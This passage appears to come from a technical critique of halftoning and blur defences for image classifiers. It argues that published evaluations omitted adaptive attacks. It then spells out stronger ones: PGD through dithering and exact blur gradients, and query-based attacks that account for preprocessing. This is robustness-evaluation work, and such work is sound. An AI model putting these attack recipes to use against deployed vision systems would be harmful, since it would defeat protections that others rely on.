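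They explain the weakness of the straight-through attack by saying that constant dithering "over-constrains" its gradients. The attack generally did worse than the oblivious attack on the dithered pipelines, with or without blur, although an attack that specialises in dithering should succeed there. It also left the undefended model with 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under the oblivious attack. The undefended result alone doesn't prove the attack was weak, because an attack tailored to one defence can fail on a model without it. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) found that images made through an approximate JPEG step no longer fooled the classifier without JPEG.

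A likely cause is that the dots change too much from one step to the next. Each step moves a pixel by only 0.24 grey levels, but this can rearrange many dots, and each gradient reflects the current arrangement. If the gradient at a pixel always had the same sign, the pixel would reach the budget of three grey levels after 13 steps. If the signs were random, 50 steps would typically move it about 1.7 levels from its start, in a direction that has little to do with the loss, so the change would be closer to random noise than to an attack.

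Even the worst case in these tests is milder than the name suggests. Belousov and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each of the ten settings and took the lowest. An attacker could try all ten on the same image, so the defence's accuracy should count only images that are still classified correctly after every attempt. Accuracy measured that way can't exceed 77.33% and could be much lower. The reported worst case also leaves out the oblivious attack, which ignores the defence. At 10, 15 and 20 levels without blur, the oblivious version of SIA reduced accuracy more than any of the ten informed versions did, although the differences are at most 1.6 points.

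### The blur that the attack left out

As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the informed attack dithers the image but doesn't blur it, while their recommended defence does both. Blur is the easier part to attack because it is a fixed weighted average, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly rather than approximate it.

The results suggest that the attack did omit the blur. Informed PGD left the blur-only defence with 87.68% accuracy, almost the same as under oblivious PGD (88.60%). In Lo and Patel's experiment, PGD with full knowledge of a Gaussian blur left a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0.20% accuracy. Their blur was weaker and their budget larger, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the undefended DINOv2 falls to 0% at a budget of 3/255, and adding a blur that an attacker can differentiate through exactly should not restore most of the model's accuracy.

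The missing attack is simple to write down. Let $B$ be the blur and $T$ the dithering. The attacker runs the image through both, gets $z=B\,T(x)$, and approximates the gradient by

$$\nabla_x L\;\approx\;B^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y).$$

Because the blur is symmetric, multiplying the gradient by $B^\top$ is the same as blurring it, apart from small differences at the image's borders. The attack would therefore favour smooth perturbations, which pass through both the dithering and the blur.

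Blurring should also help the attacker with the dithering. A halftone differs greatly from the original at individual pixels, which makes the identity a rough stand-in for the dithering, but the blur removes most of that difference. By the estimate in the previous section, the remaining noise at three levels has a standard deviation of about one grey level, so the pipeline behaves much like blur followed by faint noise. Small rearrangements of dots then change the gradient less from step to step. The blur, which Belousov and colleagues call "a second line of defense", may therefore make the dithering easier to get past for an attacker who includes it in the attack.

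The comparison with diffusion denoising has the same omission, since the attack dithered the image but did not account for the denoiser. Diffusion denoising kept 77.98% accuracy under the informed SIA, compared with 77.33% for three levels with blur. Neither figure measures accuracy against an attack designed for that defence.

### Attacks that use only the answers

One way to check for gradient masking is to attack without gradients. Decision-based attacks send images to a system and use only the class it returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the system misclassifies and gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the image misclassified. The attack was competitive with the best gradient-based attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Neither Lo and Patel nor Belousov and colleagues report trying a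 decision-based attack on halftones.

An off-the-shelf attack could make a defence look stronger than it is, though. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a standard attack on an ImageNet classifier needed a perturbation with an average 2-norm of 3.7, but 28.5 when a simple preprocessing step such as resizing came first. Longer attacks and careful tuning did not close the gap. It arises because preprocessing maps many nearby images to the same result, so the attacker wastes queries on changes that make no difference. Adding a little random noise to the input also stops many of these attacks, even though it offers much less protection against a white-box attacker.

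Their solution is to account for the preprocessing. For cropping, the attacker simply stops changing the pixels that the crop removes. This brought the distance for HopSkipJump, a common decision-based attack, down from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as without cropping. Quantisation needs another method, because its output takes only separate values. An ordinary attack adds random directions $u_b$ to the image $x$, scaled by a small $\alpha$, and estimates the gradient from which of them change the answer. The modified attack quantises each trial image first and uses the direction in which the quantised image moved:

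$$u'_b=\frac{t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)}{\|t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)\|_2},\qquad \nabla_{t(x)} S\approx\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u'_b .$$

Here $t$ is the preprocessor, $B$ is the number of trial images, $S$ is a loss that is positive when the answer is wrong, and $\phi_b$ is 1 if the system misclassified trial image $b$ and −1 if it did not. The attacker then maps the estimate back to the original image using a smooth approximation of the quantiser.

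This method relies on the preprocessor leaving its own output unchanged, so that quantising a trial image in advance doesn't alter what the classifier receives. Floyd–Steinberg dithering has this property because the first pixel of a finished halftone is already at an allowed level and passes on no error, and the same is then true of every later pixel. Dithering followed by blur lacks the property, but the attacker can dither the trial images and let the target apply the blur. The method should therefore work against halftoning, although the dots may move so much between trials that it needs many more queries than for rounding.

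The attacker doesn't need to be told the preprocessing either. Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify a common preprocessor with a few hundred queries, which an attacker doesn't have to repeat for each adversarial image. Keeping the choice of $K$ secret would therefore probably give little lasting protection. A secret key such as MoNet's is harder to discover, because there are far too many possible keys to try.

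### Tests that would settle more

The most useful test for the frozen model would be PGD through the complete defence. The forward pass would include dithering at three levels and the blur, and the backward pass would use the blur's exact gradient. The attacker should average the gradient over several copies of the image, each with a little noise added before dithering, so that no single arrangement of dots dominates. When Zhang and Liang attacked randomised discretisation, averaging over more draws kept making the attack stronger. More steps and random restarts would also help.

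For dithering without blur, the attacker could replace the identity with the linear model of error diffusion, which multiplies a flat shift by 1 and a checkerboard by 4. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is the sum of 0.3 from a smooth pattern and −0.1 from a checkerboard. The identity gives 0.2, so the attacker raises the pixel, while the linear model gives $0.3-0.4=-0.1$, so the attacker lowers it. The linear model is an average over whole photographs, so whether it improves the attack depends on how well it describes individual dots. Trying it takes almost no extra computation.

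Both studies also need to test a range of perturbation budgets. Carlini and colleagues use 8/255 as the standard max-norm limit for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but Belousov and colleagues allow only 3/255. A single budget can't show whether accuracy eventually drops to zero, as it should under a working attack. The final test of Lo and Patel's adversarially trained networks should use a much longer attack than the one used in training, and the results should include every network's clean accuracy.

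Rounding also needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Belousov and colleagues left it out of their informed tests, which they ran only on the small DINOv2. Their results for PaliGemma and the larger models, including the near-perfect retrieval score with three levels, come from oblivious attacks. Of the two studies, only Lo and Patel's compares halftoning with rounding against an attacker who knows the defence. Without adversarial training, rounding did better than halftoning under max-norm PGD.
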